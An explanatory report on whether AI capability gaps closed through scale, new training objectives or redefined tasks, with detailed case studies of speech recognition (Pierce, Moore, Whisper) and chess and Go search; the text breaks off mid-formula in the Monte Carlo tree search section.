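# Which AI capability gaps closed with scale and which needed new training objectives

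## What scale, new training signals and redefined tasks mean

An AI capability gap is a task that people did well and machines did badly at a stated date, by a stated standard. For decades, these gaps included transcribing speech, playing Go, naming the objects in a photograph, driving in city traffic and working out what a pronoun refers to. Critics often predicted that more computing power would not close a particular gap. Machines now do several of these tasks well. Some people credit the growth of computing power, others credit new ways of training, and others suspect that the task became easier because its definition changed.

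### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known case for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a researcher known for his work on reinforcement learning (training in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well). Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers improve a program by building in their own understanding of the subject, but the gains level off, and a method with less built-in knowledge and far more computation overtakes it. He thinks this happens because researchers plan for the computers they have, while the falling price of computation makes much larger ones available soon after the project ends.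 He identifies two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows, search (working through many possible moves or answers) and learning.

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the winning systems still relied on human design. His main example was the convolutional neural network, then the standard program for labelling images. Its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. He also pointed to a driving network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. Tens of millions of images had not taught the network that stop signs are red, which people know. If a larger labelled collection did teach it, people would still have supplied the knowledge through the labels. Brooks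 called this "sleight of hand" and wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, found a similar mixture in Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue searched an enormous number of positions, but it also used about 8,000 features to judge them, many drawn from expert knowledge. Nielsen also complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

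Sutton and Brooks are partly arguing about different things. Sutton's "learning" covers both feeding more computation to a system that learns from a given kind of feedback and changing the feedback. He counts learning by self-play, where a program plays against copies of itself, as a way to use computation, but it also gives the program different feedback than a library of human games would. So Sutton could be right about all his examples even if many advances involved new training signals. The essay *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* adds that success was easy to quantify in all of his fields. A chess win is unambiguous, and a transcript either matches the spoken words or it doesn't. It is much less clear what the extra computation should work on when nobody can write down the goal.

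### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a very large formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its architecture is the way the quantities in the formula feed into one another. During training, a computer runs an example through the network and calculates the loss, a number that is larger the worse the output was. It then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with more examples.

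The training signal, or objective, is the quantity this procedure raises or lowers, together with the source of the feedback. That source can be labels written by people, game results or human ratings. For most language models, it is the text itself. The model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

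Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate of the compute used to train a language model is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this estimate with its own detailed count, and the two differed by at most 10% for the models it listed.

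Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that training compute has risen 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more money. One vision network from Montréal in 2010 took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run for which it gives a figure, took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than a trillion times as many.

"Scale" here means more training compute, data or parameters, or more compute at the time of use, with the training signal unchanged.

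### What a scaling law says

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss or error falls as these inputs grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made the idea popular. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text, and E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because the next word is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

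The published constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 1.97 for Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built with about the same compute, using 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The difference in loss is small, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

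The exponents also determine how much compute it takes to reduce loss. If a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the corrected values imply that halving the avoidable loss (the part above E) takes about 49 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 400,000 times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, draws the same general conclusion from small exponents. It treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can change from one regime to another. Extrapolation is also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on larger models than those it was fitted to and found that its predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

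A bigger difficulty is that critics seldom care about loss rather than performance on a task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. It also offers a useful way to think about the rest. The training data determine a curve that links loss to capability, the loss determines where a model falls on that curve, and the scaling law determines the resources needed to get there. The curve need not be smooth, or even go upwards. But models trained on the same mix of data tend to have similar capabilities at equal loss, even when their architectures differ.

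### Three versions of "compute cannot help"

With a curve in mind, the critics' claim splits into three, and they fail in different ways.

The claim that scale *never helps* means that more compute leaves the error on the task where it was, or that the error levels off above the bar. One success by scale alone refutes this. Failures are weaker evidence for it than they look, because a flat curve can come from poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues trained small language models with many combinations of learning rate and similar settings. No scaling law was visible when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each model size, but an accurate one appeared with 256. A critic who saw only a few small, badly tuned systems could therefore have concluded in good faith that size made no difference.

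*Scale helps, but reaching the required error rate would cost more than anyone could spend.* This claim needs a date, because a critic can be right about current budgets and wrong a decade later. If compute grows fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models since 2020, a 49-fold increase takes about two and a half years and a 400,000-fold increase about eight. Most of that growth came from spending, though, so nobody should assume that it will continue.

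One objection to scaling is that it improves the wrong thing. The loss falls as predicted, but the critic's standard depends on something else. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) makes a current version of this argument: scaling makes models better at predicting text but often fails to make them more reliable, and it doesn't establish how they will perform in conditions that differ from the training data. Other researchers have responded to the problem of unfamiliar conditions by changing the training objective. Hoffmann and colleagues provide a small example of the objection. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every test collection they compared, but when they scored 25,000 unprompted Chinchilla samples for toxic language, the average was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher. It is unsurprising that better prediction did not lower the toxicity score, because the loss does not penalise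 a model for reproducing toxic text from its training data.

The "never" claim and the "wrong thing" claim can predict the same flat curve on the critic's task, but they imply different remedies. If the objective was at fault, changing it should help without much more computing power.

### The sorting rule

This report therefore uses three labels, and a case may carry more than one. The label is *scale* if more compute and data met the critic's standard using the training signal in use when the critic wrote. It is *new signal* if a new training signal met that standard with compute held roughly fixed. It is *redefined task* if the standard itself changed, so that what machines achieved differs from what the critic called impossible. Some gaps have not closed at all.

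A change of architecture gets its own entry because it can alter the scaling curve while the training signal stays the same. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of the debate over scale and built-in structure, describes work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Architectures that respected the symmetries of the physics had a different scaling exponent and kept their advantage as the networks grew. Crediting that result to scale would obscure Brooks's point. A new training signal, on the other hand, can leave the exponents nearly unchanged. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to models that learn by restoring corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. The exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models, but the optimal use of a given compute budget was a smaller model trained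 on 2.2 to 6.7 times more data.

Suppose a post office wants a machine to read handwritten addresses. Careful clerks misread 5% of them, and a critic says that no amount of compute will get a machine to that level. The engineers first train the machine to copy the clerks' old records, which contain mistakes. Its error rate is 8% plus 32% divided by the square root of compute, measured in multiples of the first training run. Later they train it on whether each letter reached the right person, and the 8% term falls to 1%.

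| Compute | Error, copying old records | Error, trained on deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 33% |
| 16 | 16% | 9% |
| 64 | 12% | 5% |
| 256 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,024 | 9% | 2% |

The error rate with copying, the old training signal, never falls below 8%, so scale alone fails. At 64 units of compute, the new signal reaches the target while copying still has a 12% error rate, so the main label for this case is *new signal*. *Scale* is a secondary label, because the system trained with the new signal on the original computer still misread a third of the letters.

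Small changes to the numbers change the conclusion. If the error floor for copying had been 2%, the machine would have met the bar at about 114 units of compute, with no new training signal. With the same floor, but with the error falling with the tenth root of compute instead of the square root, it would need some 19 billion units. That is an impossible amount now, though compute growing fivefold a year would reach it in about fifteen years. If the post office let the machine pass the hardest third of the letters to a clerk and counted errors only on the rest, the machine might be useful at 5%, but the task would have been redefined.

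Real cases rarely have both curves, because new training signals tend to arrive together with more compute, and few laboratories retrain the old system with the same amount. Without that comparison, the label is a judgement about what the old signal would have achieved at that scale.

### Why self-supervised learning makes some verdicts mixed

Self-supervised learning complicates the rule most. It trains a model on targets taken from the data itself, such as a hidden word or, most commonly, the next token. This replaced a signal that people had to produce by hand, though it can look like pure scale because the procedure stays the same as models grow. Each of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens came with a ready-made target, the token after it, so the supply of feedback no longer depended on how fast people could label. That removed much of the labelling work Brooks had complained about,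 but his objection still partly applies because people had to choose and filter the text.

So the change of training signal came first and made the later scaling possible, and both deserve credit. How the credit divides depends on when the critic wrote. If the critic wrote when systems learned from labelled examples, next-token prediction counts as a new signal, and a gap that closed as language models grew is credited to both the new signal and scale. If the critic wrote in 2021 about that year's language models, next-token prediction was already in use, so the same growth counts only as scale.

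## Speech recognition from Pierce's 1969 letter to Whisper

In 1969 John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in an acoustics journal. He had supervised the team that developed the transistor and chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), Mark Liberman's obituary of the speech researcher, quotes the letter's complaint that most people in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

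### Pierce's argument and a draft reply

Pierce thought that listeners use a rough idea of what a conversation is about to fill in the many sounds that speakers blur or drop, rather than recognising speech sound by sound. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), an essay that borrows Pierce's title, summarises Pierce's example. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Both hear the same sound, so the difference must come from their knowledge of the language. Pierce concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says, was "simply impossible" unless it was about as intelligent as a native speaker and knew the language about as well.

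Pierce's claim is close to the "wrong thing" claim about scale, because a faster computer could compare sounds more finely and still have no information about the conversation. But he allowed that a machine with enough knowledge of English could recognize speech.

A draft reply from November 1969 survives in the computer files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. It acknowledges that transcribing speech in standard English often requires understanding, but says nobody yet knew how much a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone. It adds that a program taking spoken commands could use context to rule out senseless ones, as a person would. At the time, a PDP-10 computer could recognise 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, which the draft says was too poor to be useful. With machines ten times as powerful, a screen showing the words the computer had recognised,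 and a few more years of work on the programs, the draft suggests that speech might become a practical way to control a computer, a more limited use than transcribing standard English.

Pierce's view prevailed at first. Bell Laboratories stopped its speech research for several years, according to Furui, and Liberman writes that most other American groups narrowed their work to very small problems or left the field. But the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began funding a speech-understanding project in 1971.

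### Choosing the most probable words

IBM started a speech group in 1972 for an odd reason. Its managers worried that customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of it. Frederick Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, tells this story. He led the group, which treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recording X, the program should choose the word sequence W with the highest probability P(W|X). By Bayes' rule, this equals P(X|W)P(W)/P(X). Since P(X) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it and choose

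Ŵ = argmax P(X|W) P(W)

where argmax means the W that makes the product largest. P(X|W), the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. P(W), the language model, is the probability that anyone would say W in the first place. Suppose a recording fits "grey tape" 1.5 times as well as "great ape", but the speaker works at a zoo, where people say "great ape" 90 times as often. The product favours "great ape" by 60 to 1. The language model therefore does a crude version of the guessing that Pierce described.

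IBM's language model was very crude. It estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences in a body of text. Many valid sequences never appeared in the text, and a probability of zero would have stopped the program from choosing them. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of word pairs and single words. A linguist on the team had promised to write "a little grammar" for the job but never did.

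Their acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a chain of states that correspond roughly to successive parts of its sound. At each time step, the model stays in its current state or moves to another, and it produces an acoustic measurement, with probabilities that depend on the state. The states are hidden because the recording contains only the measurements. Training starts with rough probabilities and uses them to estimate which parts of a transcribed recording belong to which states, then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates. Repeating these steps makes the recordings more probable under the model.

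Linguists objected to hidden Markov models on the grounds that no human language is a Markov process. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* answers that the method does not assume that it is. The designer chooses what information the hidden states carry, and the result only has to be a good enough approximation. Most competing systems of the early 1970s relied on hand-written rules and stored sound templates, so the probability of transcribed speech was a new training signal by comparison. By 1984, IBM's group could recognize a 5,000-word vocabulary in nearly real time, but each speaker had to train the system and pause between words.

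### How word error rate narrowed the task

In 1986 DARPA (formerly ARPA) started a new speech programme under Charles Wayne. All the groups used the same training and test recordings, and software scored their output. Liberman thinks the main motive at first was to reassure sceptics who remembered Pierce's charge that the field relied on glamour and deceit.

The score was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I)/N

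S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If a person says "please send the letter today" and the machine types "please sent letter today now", it has made one error of each type in five words, so the rate is 60%.

Word error rate made decades of small improvements visible, but it also narrowed the task from ARPA's original goal of understanding speech to transcribing it. The study group behind ARPA's 1971 project had listed six levels of knowledge that a machine would need, from acoustics up to meaning. Word error rate doesn't measure meaning, so losing the word "not" counts the same as losing "the". Transcription was already Pierce's standard, though he thought a machine could reach it only by understanding speech.

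### Moore's extrapolation

By 2003 speech researchers had a saying, "There's no data like more data". Roger Moore, in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), asked how much more data the systems would need to match a human listener. An earlier comparison had found that machines made about ten times as many errors as people.

Moore extrapolated from results that Lamel and colleagues had published for broadcast news. In one series, the error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of training speech to 21.0% with 140 hours. The decline was close to linear in the logarithm of the hours, at about 4.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the error would reach zero at nearly 10 million hours. A similar series, which used captions to filter out bad transcripts, would reach zero at about 3 million hours, and two series from a later experiment would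 do so at 600,000 to 800,000.

Moore estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. The machines would need 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. He concluded that collecting more data alone would not be a satisfactory solution and that the field needed "a change in approach that would alter the slope".

The extrapolation was shaky. People make mistakes too, so zero errors is the wrong target. If human listeners made a tenth as many errors as these machines, the target would be about 2%, and the first series would reach it at 3.3 million hours instead of 10 million. The straight line is a bigger problem, because it would eventually give a negative error rate. A power law, the kind of curve in most scaling laws, drawn through the first and last points of the same series passes within half a percentage point of the three in between, but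 it reaches 2% only after about 800 trillion hours. Measurements from 8 to 140 hours are not enough to show which estimate is closer.

### Neural networks and 680,000 hours of transcripts

Moore's change of slope came from a change in architecture. Until about 2010, the best recognisers described the sounds of each hidden state with a mixture of bell curves. Researchers then replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network and kept much of the rest of the system. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) cites two early results. With 3 hours of training speech, the neural systems were only competitive with the older ones, but with 2,000 hours of telephone calls, they made 30% fewer errors. The advantage seems to have grown with the data, although these were different tasks. The feedback still came from transcribed speech, and researchers had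 been training recognisers to separate the right words from wrong ones since the late 1980s.

Radford and colleagues then tested how much training on transcribed audio could improve speech recognition. They collected 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours paired with English translations. Their model, Whisper, takes up to 30 seconds of audio and predicts the transcript one token at a time. They used a standard Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, so that a new design would not affect the results. To measure the effect of data, they also trained medium-sized models on random fractions of the collection.

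| Hours of training audio | English word error rate | Multilingual word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The English figures are averages over 12 test sets, many of them harder than broadcast news, so their level can't be compared with Moore's. The first two doublings of the data removed 16 points, while the final 12.5-fold increase removed only one. Radford and colleagues suggest that either English recognition was approaching human accuracy or the models were too small and trained too briefly to use all the data.

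The first claim has some support. "Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision", the paper that introduced Whisper, compared it with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. The four services that used only people beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and the fifth, which combined people with software, beat it by 1.15 points.

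Moore's estimate therefore looks fairly good. He thought that the techniques of 2003 would need 100 to 1,000 times as much speech as a person does, and Whisper used 68 times as much as a ten-year-old has heard. But he was wrong to treat such a quantity as impractical. In 2003 people were asking for 5,000 hours of speech, and the web later supplied over a hundred times that, in much the same form as the captioned broadcasts in Moore's own data.

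The quality of the transcripts mattered as well as the hours of audio. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke et al., 2025) rebuilt Whisper's recipe with data that other researchers can inspect. Its smallest model had an error rate of 37.2% when trained on 2 million hours of English with unchecked transcripts. Removing every transcript with repeated lines, a common sign of machine-made text, cut the data to 1.2 million hours and the error rate to 22.7%. In a separate test on a model with 74 million parameters, 20 times as much filtered data lowered the error rate on short recordings by only 2.1 points.

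### Learning from speech without transcripts

Before Whisper, many researchers expected the next advance to come from self-supervised learning. The best-known such system was wav2vec 2.0, from Facebook's AI laboratory. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes how its network turns raw audio into a sequence of numerical descriptions and hides some of them. The network learns to pick each hidden description out of a set of decoys, using the surrounding sound. Engineers then train it briefly on transcribed speech so that it can output text. After training on 53,000 hours of unlabelled audio, it needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to get strong results on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

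Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had the same 2.7% error on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On 13 other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% error and Whisper 12.8%. Whisper therefore did not need self-supervision, but transcripts may not be the better training signal, because the two models' data also differed. The wav2vec model was trained to transcribe audiobooks, while Whisper was trained on meetings, phone calls and many other kinds of speech. Other systems with self-supervised training beat Whisper on VoxPopuli, a multilingual test set, where the best had 8.1% error against Whisper's 13.6%. Those systems, unlike Whisper, had trained on data from the same source as the test set.

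The comparison also exposed a problem with earlier claims of human parity. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 5.3% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, against 5.8% for people, and by 2021 the best systems had reached 1.4%. But systems that matched or beat a person on LibriSpeech had been trained on it, which the person had not, and they made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings. Whisper's result is more convincing because it was not trained on the benchmarks used to test it.

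### Human listeners in noise

Pierce's noisy train is harder than an audiobook. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) tested conditions close to it, comparing native British English listeners with base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. The test sentences had either pub noise or a steady noise with the frequencies of speech in the background, at several volumes relative to the voice, and some speakers wore a cotton face mask. The listeners did better than every system except the large Whisper, which did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level.

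The test favoured machines in one respect, because the sentences came without context and earlier words gave little help in predicting later ones. Listeners could therefore do little of the guessing that Pierce thought gave people their advantage. On a real train, they would know what the conversation was about. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of his claim, since the listeners had a native speaker's knowledge of English and still usually lost.

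Machines do less well in other conditions. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, measured how loud speech must be, relative to noise, for a listener to catch half the words. On unpredictable English sentences, the largest Whisper model did about as well as a person with mild hearing loss, although they estimate it can beat normal hearing in US English when there is no echo. In German, it needed speech to be 4.9 decibels louder relative to the noise than in English. In rooms with echoes, it trailed people by at least 5.9 decibels.

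In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) tested Whisper and human listeners on 40 Arabic sentences played over the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At the highest noise level, Whisper got 55% of words right, compared with 60% for 20 listeners with normal sight and hearing and 85% for 10 blind listeners. These figures may be imprecise, because the paper's results for separate sentence types do not match its overall results. But the blind listeners' lead suggests that an average listener is a modest standard for speech recognition in noise.

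### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

In good conditions, English transcription is close to solved. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems on 107 people reading the same passage in a soundproof studio, and every system's error rate was between 0.8% and 2.5%. When the same people whispered, the error rates of several systems, including Gemini and ElevenLabs, rose by less than one percentage point. The error rate of one version of Whisper rose from 1.0% to 42.9% because a separate speech detector discarded much of the audio before it reached the recogniser, a problem that more training of the recogniser would not fix.

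Most other languages are further behind, mainly for lack of data. Radford and colleagues found that, across the languages in Whisper's collection, the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in transcribed speech. On this trend, a language with 1,000 hours and a 40% error rate would need 256,000 hours to reach 10%. Most of the languages had less than 1,000. The trend is only a rough guide, because it comes from comparing different languages rather than adding data to one, and Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than it predicts. OWLS, a 2025 study of scaling laws for multilingual speech recognition, used up to 360,000 hours and reports that more data and larger models both clearly helped, especially outside English.

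Whisper also sometimes invents a fluent sentence that nobody said when the audio is unclear. In Patman and Chodroff's experiment, listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write a fragment. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. Whisper tended to write a complete, grammatical sentence with the gaps filled in wrongly, according to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, by Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, similarly found that Whisper matched or beat listeners on accuracy, but that its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially in heavy noise.

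Word error rate gives developers little reason to stop a system from inventing words. A system that leaves a gap in place of four spoken words gets four errors, while one that fills the gap with four guesses gets at most four, and fewer if any guess is right. A reader would much prefer the gap, which at least shows that something is missing.

The training signal has a similar flaw. Early Whisper models often added a speaker's name, almost always the wrong one. Many web transcripts include speakers' names, so the loss penalised the model for omitting them even when nothing in the audio revealed them. Radford and colleagues fixed this with a short round of training on transcripts without names. Larger models confused similar-sounding words less often, but invented text and endlessly repeated phrases were harder to reduce. The team suggested better transcripts and reinforcement learning as remedies.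 This supports the "wrong thing" claim in a small way, since part of the remaining error depends on what training on the transcripts rewards.

The gap in data efficiency also remains. The Whisper model that beat Patman and Chodroff's listeners had trained on more than 500 years of audio, or about 4.4 million hours, which is 440 times what Moore's ten-year-old has heard. Moore had predicted that machines trained on 10,000 hours would have an error rate between 10% and 20%, and the medium-sized Whisper model trained on 13,621 hours scored 14.4%. The tests differ, so the match is partly luck, but after two decades of new architectures, the amount of speech a child hears was still not enough for a machine. Self-supervision reduces the need for transcripts more than the need for audio, since wav2vec 2.0 still trained on 53,000 hours, five times the child's total. Children also see what people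 are talking about and can answer back, so hours of audio understate how much information they get.

### Verdict under the sorting rule

The main label for Pierce's criticism is *new signal*, with *scale* second. The recognisers he criticised relied largely on hand-designed rules and templates, and more computing power would have run those faster without adding any knowledge of English. Later systems gained the knowledge of language he said machines lacked by training on transcribed speech and ordinary text. Getting from IBM's 5,000-word system to Whisper then took far more data and computing power, and a change of architecture. Pierce was right that a machine that types speech well has to guess from context, but he overestimated how much intelligence the guessing requires. Counts of three-word sequences were already useful, and Whisper transcribes speech without anything like a native speaker's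 general understanding.

The gap Moore described in 2003 is labelled *scale*, with a separate entry for architecture. Training on transcripts was standard by then, and Whisper came close to professional transcribers in English with the same kind of feedback. Moore was right that the approach also had to change. How much of the improvement came from data and how much from architecture is a judgement, because nobody has shown how a 2003 recogniser would perform if trained on 680,000 hours of audio. *Redefined task* applies only to ARPA's goal of understanding speech and to the early claims of parity on audiobooks. Accurate transcription in languages with little recorded speech is still an open gap, as is learning to recognise speech from as little of it as a child hears.

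## Chess and Go through deeper search and self-play

Chess and Go programs don't need human examples, whereas speech recognisers had to learn from recordings that people made and transcribed. The rules of each game determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can play as many games as its owners will pay for. Critics still had good reasons to think that computing power would not be enough.

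### Dreyfus on counting out and zeroing in

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He pointed out that a program Simon had helped write had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.

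Dreyfus blamed "exponential growth", in which every extra move multiplies the number of positions. A program has to ignore most of them, and nobody had found a reliable rule for choosing which. He thought people avoid the problem by "zeroing in" on part of the board, for instance by noticing an undefended rook, before "counting out" moves and replies. Simon and his colleagues had estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving. Dreyfus thought this was too few to find the rook by enumeration, which he argued was the only method available to digital computers.

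Dreyfus also made an argument about judging positions. A program that cannot search to the end of the game must score the positions where it stops, and the score has to reflect things like whether a piece is in danger. That depends on the defenders, the attackers and whether checkmate is near, which in turn depend on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus expected more careful definitions to become circular, at which point the limits of chess programs would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He classed chess and Go together as "uncomputable games".

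According to a footnote in the same paper, however, programs without human rules of thumb had done at least as well as programs with them wherever the two had been compared, in chess, checkers and logic.

### What looking ahead costs

A game-tree search starts from the current position and branches into every legal move, every reply, and so on. The program scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. With b legal moves per position and d moves of lookahead, there are about b^d sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for a whole game of chess, which makes roughly 10¹²³ sequences. For Go, it puts b at about 250 and d at about 150, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰.

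Programs therefore stop early and apply an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning. They also skip branches that cannot affect the choice. If one reply refutes a move, the program does not need to examine the other replies. At best, this pruning reduces b^d to about its square root.

A machine that checks 200 million positions a second would need a little over five minutes to look 14 single moves ahead in chess, where perfect pruning leaves 35⁷, or about 64 billion, positions. The same search in Go would take nearly ten years, because perfect pruning leaves 250⁷, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, positions.

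### Deeper search in chess

In 1982 Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play against copies of itself that searched one ply (a single move by one player) less. From 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. Five later results with other versions and programs ranged from 195 to 232 points per ply.

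Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected these results and warned that the matches, many of only 20 games, were too short to show whether the gains were constant. By his formula, a 75% score over 20 games is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, or a rating lead of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz therefore ran 17,150 games between versions of a commercial program, Fritz 6, that searched one ply apart, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. The extra ply still helped at greater depths, but it helped less, because the deeper-searching version won less often and drew more often while its losses stayed steady.

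With ideal pruning, searching one ply deeper in chess takes about six times as much computation. This exponential growth worried Dreyfus, but computers were also getting faster exponentially. Deep Thought, the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, searched about 700,000 positions a second in 1988. IBM's Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chips to search about 200 million a second, and in May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½.

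Deep Blue's evaluation function was still hand-written, with the thousands of features that Nielsen described. Dreyfus's loop did not stop it because search replaced some of the definitions that programmers would otherwise have had to write. A program can check whether a rook is in danger by playing out the captures, so the evaluation function only has to be roughly right about the resulting positions.

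Sutton recalls that researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs objected to Deep Blue's victory because brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. Simon and his colleagues had wanted their programs to explain human thinking, and Deep Blue explained very little of it. For that goal, the task had changed from modelling a player's thought to beating the player. But Simon's prediction was about winning, and Dreyfus had used the programs' poor play as evidence. Deep Blue refuted Dreyfus's view of what digital computers could do in chess, though it did not test his account of how people play.

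### Why the recipe stalled in Go

The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) appeared two months after Kasparov's defeat. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the paper that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," and perhaps longer. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game.

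Go was difficult for programs because of the number of possible moves and also because its positions are hard to evaluate. A deeper search is not much use if the program misjudges the positions it reaches. In chess, adding up the pieces (a pawn is worth 1, a rook 5, a queen 9) gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Go, all stones are alike, and players try to surround territory and each other's stones. A single stone can lead to the capture of a large group, so counting territory during the game is not a very good guide to who is ahead. Experts judge whether a group is "alive" or "dead" by recognising patterns that they find hard to put into rules.

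Fotland wrote rules for his program, The Many Faces of Go, which recognised about 1,100 patterns and used some 200 strategic ideas to narrow roughly 200 legal moves to 5 or 10. It was still weak. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a game from August 1998 in which the program received a 29-stone handicap.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which can judge a position without a hand-written formula. The program plays a quick, partly random game from the position to the end and records who won. It builds its tree by repeating four steps:

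1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each turn until the path leaves the tree.
2. Add the new position to the tree.
3. Play a quick game from there to the end.
4. Update the average result of every move along the path.

After thousands of repetitions, it plays the move that it has tried most often. In the version that AlphaGo's developers later used, the most promising move is the one with the largest

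Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

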